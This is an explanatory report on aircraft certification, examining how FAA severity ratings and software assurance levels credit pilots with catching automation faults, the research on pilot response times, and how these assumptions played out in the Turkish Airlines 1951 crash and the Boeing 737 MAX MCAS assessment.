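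### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

An engineer can estimate how often a relay fails from the records of many similar relays, and combine such estimates to see whether a design meets its target failure rate. This does not work for software, because the target rates are too low to demonstrate in any practical test. The FAA adds that engineers can find design errors in a simple system by testing exhaustively, but in a complex one they may be unable to identify every state the system can be in, or there may be too many tests to run. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. The more severe the failure condition, the more rigorous this work must be.

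The FAA defines a mistake in requirements or code as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The calculated probabilities therefore mainly describe hardware. This makes the severity rating more important for software. A program whose failure is rated major instead of catastrophic goes through fewer checks, so it is more likely to keep its faults, whereas a given relay fails just as often under either rating.

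### How the pilot enters the rating

The FAA lists the crew's ability to recognise a failure and limit its effects as one of the factors that can lower the failure's severity rating. It adds that manufacturers should not use crew action in place of appropriate system design.

A manufacturer that counts on pilots to contain a fault should verify that the aircraft indicates the fault, that pilots will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and it should be in the flight manual. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make these judgements together, and complicated cases may need simulator or flight tests.

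If the indications of a fault are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilot always completes the corrective action successfully. The FAA does not require an estimate of the probability of crew error because it does not consider it feasible to calculate one.

### One trim failure, rated twice

In a hypothetical airliner, the automatic trim can tilt the stabiliser by 0.25 degrees per second. The elevators can balance up to 5 degrees of unwanted tilt, and beyond that the nose drops whatever the pilot does. During a climb, the trim starts to run nose-down without a command.

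If nobody acts, the stabiliser reaches 5 degrees after 20 seconds and the aircraft dives into the ground. If the pilot takes one second to recognise the failure and three more to switch off the trim, the stabiliser is only 1 degree out of position. The pilot can then hold the nose up with moderate force, wind the stabiliser back by hand and continue without automatic trim. This is significantly more work for the pilot, so the failure is classed as major instead of catastrophic.

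| | No pilot action | Prompt, correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Major |
| Target per flight hour | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| May a single failure cause it? | No | Yes |
| Safety analysis | Detailed, usually with calculated probabilities | Comparison with a similar system and its service record may be enough |
| Software level | A | C |
| Test coverage of code | Every condition in every decision (MC/DC) | Every statement |

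With the milder rating, the manufacturer may connect the trim to one sensor instead of two or three, and the software has fewer objectives to meet. A good service record may also make up much of the safety case, although the faulty inertial unit on Malaysia Airlines flight 124 came from a product line with one.

Rating uncommanded trim as major rather than catastrophic makes the target 10,000 times looser. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the major rating would allow about 30 uncommanded trim movements a year, and the catastrophic rating would allow one in about 330 years. For the fleet to be equally safe under both ratings, crews would have to stop the trim in time in all but one of 10,000 cases. If they failed once in 1,000, there would be a crash about every 33 years, ten times the target rate. A real design might fail much less often than its target allows,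 but the rating does not require it to.

Certification still takes some account of what would happen if the pilot did not act. The FAA regards a condition as unsafe if it would become hazardous or catastrophic without correct crew action. The aircraft must then warn the crew while they can still recover, unless its own behaviour makes the problem obvious. Suppose the crew in this example would notice the trim failure too late without an alert. A trim failure combined with a failed alert would be catastrophic, so the combination has to meet the one-in-a-billion target. If the trim fails once in 100,000 hours, the alert can be out of action no more than one time in 10,000. The manufacturer has to show that the alert is that reliable. The pilot's response would have to be equally reliable, but no one is required to show that it is.

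The rating also depends heavily on how long engineers assume the pilot takes to respond. A pilot who takes 12 seconds finds the stabiliser 3 degrees out of position and may need both hands, and perhaps the other pilot, to hold the nose up. Engineers would probably call that hazardous, which means level B software and a target of one in 10 million.

### Where the three seconds and the one second came from

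The four seconds in the example come from the FAA's guidance on autopilot tests in airliners, which allows one second for recognition and three for reaction, counted from the malfunction itself. Older guidance for small aircraft started the clock later. According to Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, FAA guidance from 1991 gave the pilot three seconds from first detecting an uncommanded bank. In that time, an autopilot driving a control surface at its maximum rate must not bank the aircraft beyond 60 degrees or take the load on the airframe outside 0 to 2 g. After a pitch or trim failure, the aircraft must not stall, exceed its limit speed or need excessive force to recover. On a coupled approach, in which the autopilot follows the landing guidance, the delay was one second, on the theory that pilots watch their instruments more closely then. Counting from detection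 leaves out the time it takes to notice the failure, which is very short for a test pilot who is waiting for it.

The evidence for these delays was weak. Beringer and Harris, who worked at the FAA's medical research institute, quote a 1983 paper by Cooling and Herbers that found no studies to support either figure. They also report a suggestion that the data came from a study of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in the 1960s. If so, the FAA was applying airline crews' reaction times to private pilots, even though no regulation required private pilots to have any autopilot training.

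The airliner figures had no better support. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification of the 737 MAX. The panel could identify no studies behind the figures, while FAA and NASA experiments had measured much longer response times. It also observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned a test procedure into the design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, but an airline pilot on an ordinary flight isn't expecting one. Manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could easily treat that minimum as typical.

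The panel also recommended reviewing the US rule on out-of-trim flight, particularly for automatic systems that depend on the pilot to stop a runaway. The rule prescribes a three-second trim movement. On the imaginary airliner, the trim moves 0.75 degrees in three seconds, and it takes 5 degrees of movement to lose the aircraft.

### What the August 2024 rule changed

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule published in August 2024 and effective from 26 September, was mainly about latent failures. A latent failure happens in service but goes undetected and triggers no alert, whereas a latent fault is in the software from the start. For example, an alert may stop working without anyone noticing. The aircraft still flies normally, but it is one more failure away from an accident.

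Until then, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and minimize how long any that remain can stay hidden. The rule is stricter where just two failures would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding fault tolerance is impractical. The chance that the latent failure is present must be no more than one in 1,000. Once it is present, the other failure must be remote, meaning a chance of no more than about one in 100,000 per hour.

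Both limits apply in addition to the one-in-a-billion target. On the imaginary airliner, an alert that is dead one time in 1,000 would be acceptable only if the trim failed no more than once in a million hours. If the trim fails once in 100,000 hours, the alert can be dead no more than one time in 10,000, as before.

The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because European rules had contained similar requirements since 2020 and manufacturers selling in both markets already had to meet them. The rule also formally divided the old US "major" class into major and hazardous, which was already common practice. Because the FAA classes a mistake in code as an error, the new rule set no numerical limit on software faults like the one on flight 124.

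The treatment of pilot response changed much less. The rule sets no response time, but it requires the aircraft to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner". The FAA added that phrase at the request of Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities. Canada's authority also wanted the definitions of "major" and "hazardous" to mention how hard the pilot must work to keep control, with "considerable" compensation for major and "intense" compensation for hazardous. The FAA refused because the definitions already covered crew workload and matched the European ones.

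The accompanying guidance is voluntary but goes further than the rule. It contains the checks on indications, recognition and timely action, and recommends that manufacturers consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing. If pilots might not respond as expected in the time available, the manufacturer should work out which tasks or systems need to change.

A 2020 US law sets a stronger requirement. FAA (2021) summarises it as a ban on new or amended type certificates unless the applicant has accounted for realistic pilot response times. The text that GAMA reproduces requires test data, analysis or other technical validation, and covers passenger aircraft with 30 or more seats. But the ban begins only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review ordered by the same law.

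### Should the pilot's response count?

An airliner would be hard to certify without any credit for its crew. If an autopilot disconnects in cruise and nobody takes the controls, the aircraft will eventually crash, so even this routine event would count as catastrophic. Designers would have to add automatic back-ups for failures that any airline pilot can handle, and the back-ups would introduce their own software faults. The FAA has kept the targets derived for Concorde because it considers the safety achieved in service with this approach still acceptable.

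Pilots also deal with failures that nobody foresaw, as the captain of flight 124 did. This is an excellent reason to have pilots, but a weaker reason to relax the requirements on foreseeable failures. If a rating already assumes that the pilot will stop the trim, the pilot can't also be counted as extra protection against that failure.

The main objection to the credit is that the analysis treats the pilot's success as certain. Engineers list failures separately, but crews can face several problems at once. A false sensor reading may set off several alerts while also causing the software to move the stabiliser. After the 737 MAX accidents, Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, noted that the crews had faced multiple alarms at once. As quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he said they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

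An optimistic assumption about the pilot's ability to catch a fault also makes the software more likely to contain one. The assumption lowers the software's rating, and a lower rating means less checking before the aircraft flies. Both protections are then weaker, even though the assessment counts on the pilot to make up for the software.

GAMA does not propose ending credit for the pilot's response. It recommends that manufacturers demonstrate response times with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise, and change the design or the safety assessment if the times are too long. This seems right, and repeating each severity rating with slower responses would help. When an autopilot disconnects in level cruise, the aircraft is left in trim, and a pilot who takes 20 seconds to respond will usually find it close to where it was. In the same 20 seconds, the runaway trim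 goes from major to hazardous to catastrophic. Credit for the pilot is reasonable for the disconnect, but for the runaway trim the manufacturer would need either very good evidence that pilots respond within four seconds or a design that stops the trim by itself.

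## How quickly do pilots notice and correct an automation fault?

When pilots get a clear warning of a familiar failure, they usually start to respond within about five seconds, roughly the time assumed in certification. They may need half a minute or more if the failure is slow, unfamiliar or silent, and some never work out what is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and small groups of pilots, so the difference between the two cases is better established than any exact time.

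### Autopilot failures in a simulated Piper Malibu

Beringer and Harris, who found little evidence for the FAA's three-second delay, ran two experiments in a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a small single-engine aircraft. In the first, 29 pilots qualified to fly on instruments made a simulated round trip from Oklahoma City. They talked to air traffic control, watched for other aircraft and used the autopilot as much as possible. The researchers told them the study was about routine autopilot use, but something failed every 13 to 15 minutes.

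In one failure, the autopilot rolled the aircraft beyond its target bank at 6 degrees per second. The fastest pilot switched the autopilot off after 1.8 seconds and the slowest after 107.1 seconds. About half switched it off within 8 seconds, and 69% within 13.

To compare this with the FAA's 60-degree limit, suppose that the aircraft starts with its wings level and nobody opposes the roll. The bank is then:

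- after 3 seconds, 18 degrees
- after 8 seconds, 48 degrees
- after 13 seconds, 78 degrees

Only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees in any recovery during the first experiment. The aircraft passes the limit after 10 seconds, so simple arithmetic suggests that about a third of the pilots would have exceeded it. That estimate is too high because it assumes that pilots do nothing until they disconnect the autopilot, and many of them were already turning the control wheel against the roll.

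The times that Beringer and Harris reported also can't be compared directly with the FAA's three seconds, because they were measured from the start of the failure, while the FAA's ran from detection. The fairer comparison is with the four seconds that testers allowed in practice for detection and reaction together. The 18 pilots who went straight for the disconnect averaged 5.9 seconds, and an allowance of nine seconds would have covered about 90% of them.

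Ten other pilots first flew against the autopilot and disconnected it after an average of 26 seconds. Some pilots do this deliberately, to find out what is wrong before they switch anything off. An owner who will have to pay a technician has a reason to observe the fault first, and some flying organisations prefer pilots to work with a mildly faulty autopilot. Training did not prevent this behaviour. In a gentler roll failure, the pilots who flew against the autopilot, including four of the five FAA pilots in the sample, reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and instrument practice as those who disconnected at once.

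### Slow failures and runaway trim

The second experiment tested 24 pilots, including some from the first experiment, on failures that were either more violent or harder to see. The table gives the main results from both experiments.

| Failure | Effect | Response timed | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll servo | Rolls at 12–15° per second | First response | 3.1 s | 4.9 s |
| Commanded roll | Rolls at 6° per second | Autopilot off | 8.5 s | 107.1 s |
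| Pitch sensor drift | Nose drops at 0.2° per second | First response | 12.5 s | 73.7 s |
| Failed attitude indicator | Autopilot follows a slowly drifting display into a bank | Problem recognised | 34.8 s | 263.0 s |
| Runaway trim, nose-up | Trim keeps raising the nose | Circuit breaker pulled | 23.5 s | 109.7 s |
| Runaway trim, nose-down | Trim keeps lowering the nose | Circuit breaker pulled | 16.1 s | 160.0 s |

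Pilots contained the violent roll more easily than the slow drift of the attitude indicator. They caught the roll so quickly that the bank reached only 38 degrees on average, compared with 48 degrees during the drift. They had usually levelled the wings before they worked out which instrument had failed, and a faint horizon between the cloud layers helped them. In the first experiment, three pilots never diagnosed a slow pitch drift and flew by hand against the autopilot, which was still engaged.

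Runaway nose-down trim was the most dangerous failure. The autopilot hides it at first by using the elevator to hold the nose up against the trim. Pressing the disconnect button removes this elevator input, and the trim motor starts again as soon as the pilot lets go of the button. The correct response is to hold the button down and then pull the trim's circuit breaker. Half the pilots had taken some action within about 6 seconds. In one run that ended badly, the nose was already 18 degrees below the horizon by then.

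Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover. The researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft was just above the ground or beyond its limit speed. Most of the 24 had begun to act early enough, so a test that recorded only the first reaction would have missed these failures.

Half of the group had a warning tone as well as a light for this failure. Seven of the 12 pilots with the tone failed to recover, compared with six of the 12 without it. A modest benefit might not show up in groups this small, but the tone also made no visible difference to how quickly pilots first responded. The tone was steady and high-pitched, which is easier to miss than an intermittent sound, and two pilots in the first experiment never heard it, possibly because of hearing loss. Even when pilots heard the tone, it gave them no information about the circuit breaker.

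These tests were harsher than real flying in some respects. The autopilot that Beringer and Harris imitated disconnects itself when the trim runs away, but they removed this feature to create a worst case. The simulator did not move, so pilots could not feel a sudden roll. All the pilots flew alone. In the second experiment, half the pilots held airline transport licences, but most had not used an autopilot for more than six months.

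### Test pilots and airline pilots

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots, all of whom had been A320 captains, in an Airbus A320 simulator. Each pilot faced three problems. Two came with an alert, and the third was a blockage of all the airspeed probes at 5,000 feet, which the pilots had to detect by noticing that the indicated speed did not fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust.

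| Event | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with spoken warning | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Jammed stabiliser, with warning message | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |
| Unreliable airspeed, no warning | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Both groups took about four or five seconds when they received an alert. Without one, the test pilots took more than four times as long, and the airline pilots took about nine or ten times as long.

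Part of the delay came from the failure itself, because a blocked probe traps the old air pressure and the indicated speed goes wrong only gradually as the aircraft climbs. The measured time also ran until the pilot had levelled the aircraft, so it included diagnosis and action as well as detection. But these factors applied to both groups and can't explain the 19-second difference between them. The likely reason is that the test pilots had more practice with unusual failures, but they also had about 3,400 more flying hours on average, and an experiment with 16 people can't separate the two effects.

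A certification trial with test pilots would give a roughly accurate estimate of how quickly airline pilots respond to obvious failures, but a far too optimistic one for subtle failures. Even the airline pilots' time of 42.63 seconds may be optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues had told all participants to expect unexpected events.

### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies that all of them had practised. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists these as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but took longer and often struggled or made critical errors when the circumstances were unfamiliar.

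These pilots clearly knew how to recover, so their difficulty was recognising the emergency in a new form. Ordinary drills give no practice at this because "people know exactly what's coming and when", as Casner said in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society release.

Pilots can also fail to recall the procedure. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a review for the FAA, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) describe a 2005 experiment in which a researcher named Au sat 16 Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of their cockpit. Au described the signs of five failures, including runaway stabiliser trim, and asked the pilots to respond as they would in flight. None of the five had its own warning light. Although the pilots were in no danger and had nothing else to attend to, they had trouble identifying the causes,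 and they left out steps, added steps or chose the wrong checklist.

Some emergency checklists begin with memory items, which pilots must carry out before they consult the checklist. Military pilots in a 1979 study rehearsed theirs at least three times a month, and those who failed the monthly test could lose permission to fly. Au reported that airline pilots studied them only before a proficiency check, every 6 or 12 months. The UK aviation authority advises at most six memory items. One airline had ten for runaway stabiliser trim alone on the 737NG, the generation before the MAX.

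### Startle and surprise

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, distinguish startle from surprise, terms that pilots and investigators often use interchangeably. Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense and apparently threatening. It begins with a reflex, usually within a tenth of a second, and if the threat continues, heart rate and blood pressure rise. Surprise is the reaction to an event that does not fit what the person expected and is hard to explain at first. A lightning strike during a forecast thunderstorm may startle a pilot without much surprise, while a display that quietly goes blank may surprise a pilot without much startle.

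Startle or surprise could slow a pilot down. Startle pulls attention towards the threat, while surprise forces the pilot to find a new explanation for what the aircraft is doing. To compare them, Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. While they flew, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks suggested that they had less attention to spare.

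The pilots clicked 49 milliseconds later for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no separate significant effect. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would therefore add about 0.2 seconds to a very simple decision. That is far too little to explain delays of 20 or 40 seconds, although several slow decisions in a row would add up. An engine failure slowed the clicks by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after adjusting for startle and surprise, and it cut accuracy by about 26 percentage points. In this experiment, flying a difficult aircraft took more of the pilots' attention than startle did.

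In another scenario, a bird damaged the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a continuous false stall warning. The aircraft was flying normally, so the pilots had nothing to correct. Their clicks still slowed about as much as in the scenarios where they had to struggle to control the aircraft, possibly because the noise never stopped.

Chen and colleagues accept that real emergencies probably startle pilots more, since pilots in a simulator know that no one will be hurt. They also doubt that their events were puzzling enough to test surprise properly. An odd-or-even task is a poor substitute for finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault, where surprise would probably delay pilots most.

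Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, compared how trainee pilots flew during mild and urgent events. In a familiar single-engine simulator, flying errors were about 14% larger during a stall than during an instrument failure. The difference between urgent and mild events was much larger in a less familiar twin-engine simulator, where the urgent event was an engine failure. The researchers conclude that familiarity protects performance. This is plausible, but the error score also includes the deviations in speed and height that a stall or engine failure causes whatever the pilot does. The two experiments also used different trainees and different emergencies.

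### What training changed

Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested a short course with 40 airline crews, giving half of them a briefing and an hour of simulator practice. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, these crews learned a fixed set of callouts: put the nose on the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, and only then analyse the problem. The trained crews flew better in the test scenarios, but they had also just had an extra hour in the simulator, which may account for some of the benefit.

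The callouts put the aircraft into a safe state before the crew diagnoses the fault. This gives the crew more time before the situation becomes unrecoverable, but it doesn't make diagnosis any faster. It works only if the aircraft responds to the controls while the crew is thinking.

Pilots can also be trained to recognise failures. In a Dutch experiment, two groups of ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures on an unfamiliar aircraft. One group knew which failure was coming each time, and the other faced the failures in a mixed order with little warning. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but later understood and handled a new combination of them better than the first group. When the airspeed indicator failed, which neither group had practised, there was no significant difference between them. The varied training therefore helped with failures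 similar to those practised, but there was no sign that it made pilots better at handling surprises in general. The tests came straight after practice, so they did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect emergencies to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves. Advanced aircraft can be in too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. Training for specific faults will therefore cover a shrinking share of those that still reach the crew.

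### Faults that nothing announces

In most of these experiments something went wrong every few minutes, so even pilots who did not know what would happen soon learned to expect faults. Airline pilots, by contrast, may watch an autopilot work correctly for months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the automation does it properly. That person has to take over in abnormal conditions, when the task is hardest, with little recent practice at it.

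Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. The Malibu's autopilot did this when it held the nose up against the runaway trim.

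Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the monitoring part of this argument in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of engine gauges and corrected any fault. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteer then had to correct. Its reliability stayed constant through each session for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

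Volunteers using automation with constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those using automation with varying reliability caught about four-fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the faults with either system. The researchers called the effect complacency. People with several tasks stopped attending to the one that seemed not to need them, which explains the effect better than laziness does.

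Later experiments came closer to the conditions in a cockpit. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each person only one failure to catch in half an hour, and fewer people caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that monitoring got worse as the automation became more reliable. This matters because the automation in the 1993 experiment missed at least one fault in eight, which no airline would accept in an autopilot. The volunteers in such experiments were often students, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found the effect in experts too. They concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

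Neville Moray, a specialist in human monitoring, objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Suppose a pilot looks at the thrust display once every 40 seconds, and a thrust fault becomes unrecoverable in 10 seconds. The pilot will see the fault in time only one time in four. That could still be the best way to divide attention among the displays, given how rarely thrust goes wrong. Moray's objection shifts blame away from the pilot, but it also weakens the case for relying on the pilot to catch faults. If even a perfect monitor misses three such faults in four, telling crews to be more careful will not help much.

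Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and attitude much more than the small labels that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself, and some saw the new label without understanding what it meant for the aircraft.

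### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used that reading and closed the throttles, as it was designed to do just before touchdown. Its software did not compare the reading with the right altimeter, which was working. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, so it kept following the glide path and raised the nose as the aircraft slowed.

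According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain who was instructing, a first officer still in training on the route, and a safety pilot. The label on their displays had changed to RETARD, but idle thrust looked right at first because the aircraft had joined the glide path from above and needed to lose speed. The crew were also still completing the landing checklist.

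The throttles stayed closed for roughly 100 seconds, but the speed was not alarming for most of that time. It fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, and the stall warning came at 460 feet. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, the speed was visibly too low for about 25 seconds before the warning. The airline pilots in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were expecting a problem and still took longer than that to deal with their airspeed failure.

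When the warning sounded, the first officer began to push the thrust levers forward. The captain took control, the forward push stopped, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

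The aircraft lost height for a long time before the stall warning sounded, and by then it was too low for the crew to survive a nine-second response. At cruising altitude, they would probably have survived the same delay.

### Faults that crews do catch

Accident reports and experiments give a gloomy picture partly because researchers choose to study problems. Crews regularly deal with failures on ordinary flights. Chandra and colleagues cite data from cockpit observers showing that malfunctions posed some threat to control of the flight path on 20% of normal flights. Peng and colleagues quote a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. Together, these figures imply more than a million flights with such a malfunction for every fatal accident.

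Most of these malfunctions were probably minor, and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, so this impressive record doesn't mean that pilots fail only once in a million attempts. Calculating their failure rate would require a count of the malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the crew, and nobody has that count.

In individual cases, crews have done things that an alert could not. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 incidents that pilots reported to a confidential NASA system. In one, the crew found a fuel imbalance during a routine check, before any warning appeared, and later shut down an engine and landed safely. In another, the crew felt unusual vibration while the engine's temperature was still within limits, and knew that the aircraft had a similar problem on its previous flight. A third crew saw normal hydraulic pressure but no fluid, guessed that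 the whole system was about to fail, and was ready when it did.

Burian and Barshi (2003), whose work Chandra and colleagues summarise, read 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal events from the same NASA system and judged that crews had handled 25 of them well. Crews usually resolved the kinds of emergency they had trained for, but many of the emergencies were of other kinds. Because pilots choose which events to report and write from memory, 25 out of 107 is not a success rate for the airline industry. It may well understate how often crews cope, since pilots have less reason to report an uneventful recovery.

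Newer aircraft seem to make the pilot's job easier. Roelen and Wever (2005) studied 476 accidents from the 1990s and found inappropriate responses to system failures in 25% of cases on the oldest aircraft but only 4% on the latest. Chandra and colleagues criticize the scoring because it counted pilots as wrong for following their airline's procedure when the manufacturer's was different. The study also covered only accidents, so it left out failures that crews fully contained.

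In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues put 18 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator and drained one of its hydraulic systems near the end of the cruise. All 18 flights landed safely, including those on which one pilot was absent for part or all of the time. With both pilots present, crews began the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average. This is much slower than the few seconds in certification tests, but the delay did no harm because the failure came with warning lights and its own checklist, and the aircraft stayed fully controllable.

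Simulators may make pilots look better or worse at handling faults than they are, because pilots in a simulator expect trouble but know they are safe. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, David Woods, who has studied complex human-machine systems for more than 40 years, warns that responses in a simulator can be very different from those in real events. Valerie Gawron of MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA, said that the industry had never obtained broad measures of what happens when safety problems arise on commercial flights.

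Researchers would also need larger samples. If 18 crews out of 18 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, at the usual 95% confidence. In the earlier example of runaway trim, crews had to succeed in all but one of 10,000 cases for the milder severity rating to be as safe as the stricter one. To show this, researchers would have to surprise about 30,000 crews in a row with the fault and see every one of them stop the trim in time.

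## Why did pilot override fail on the Boeing 737 MAX?

In October 2018 and March 2019, three Boeing 737 MAX crews faced runaway trim on passenger flights. Each time, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was moving the stabiliser because of false data from one sensor. The first crew stopped it after almost four minutes. The other two crews lost control, and everyone on board died.

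### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation, the 737NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, they tend to push the nose up. FAA (2020) explains that, without a correction, the control column would have felt lighter than US rules allow near a stall or in a tight manoeuvre. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilts the stabiliser nose-down in these conditions so that the pilot has to pull harder. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, adds that MCAS also had a commercial purpose, which was to make the MAX handle so much like the 737NG that pilots needed no simulator training to switch to it.

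MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps (the wing panels extended for take-off and landing) retracted. The MAX has two flight control computers and an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, using only the sensor on its own side. If that sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed or 0.65 degrees at high speed, where the tail has more effect. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27 degrees per second, so the full 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.

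A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its current position. In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would soon fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its original position. With a sensor that always read too high, the cycle could continue for as long as the pilot kept trimming.

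Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot takes back only 1.5, the aircraft is 1 degree out of trim after the first cycle and 5 degrees out after the fifth. A pilot who never touched the trim switches would face only the first 2.5 degrees, because nothing would reset MCAS. KNKT therefore lists leaving the switches alone as one of three ways to recover, along with trimming back fully and using the cut-out switches. But pilots learn to relieve a heavy column with trim, and a crew that had never heard of MCAS could hardly have guessed that trimming back partway was worse than not trimming at all.

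Boeing had also removed an older form of override. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stops electric nose-down trim. MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling, so Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back still raised the elevators but no longer stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

The code met its requirements, but the requirements were faulty because they allowed one false reading to move the stabiliser repeatedly.

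### How the danger passed review

Boeing first assessed the hazard in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Pilots in an engineering simulator found they could counter an uncommanded movement with the column alone. Boeing rated this failure as major in normal flight.

The rating depended on assumptions about pilot response that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models. Boeing assumed that the pilot would easily recognise the movement and oppose it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that the pilot would immediately trim away the extra force and, if needed, carry out the memory items for a runaway stabiliser. Following FAA guidance, Boeing expected a response within three seconds.

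In March 2016, after flight tests showed that MCAS needed a stronger effect near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It reviewed the hazard rating and kept it because its engineers reasoned that high speed was still the worst case, and the limit there had hardly changed. It is unclear whether pilots tried the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. KNKT reports in one place that they did and rated it minor, and in another that the simulations went no further than 0.6 degrees.

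The simulations also left out the failure that would set MCAS off. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not feed in a false angle of attack, so the pilots in the simulator did not get the other warnings that a false reading triggers on the real aircraft. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), these include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the pilot to trim out each movement.

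Because the rating was only major, Boeing could rely on one sensor and did not have to carry out the two detailed analyses that trace how individual failures lead to a dangerous result. KNKT argues that a hazardous rating would have required a second sensor, but the failure data make this less certain. Boeing had records of 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on the 737. That is about one per 10 million hours, roughly the limit for a hazardous condition. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor, whatever its failure rate.

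Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. KNKT concludes that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

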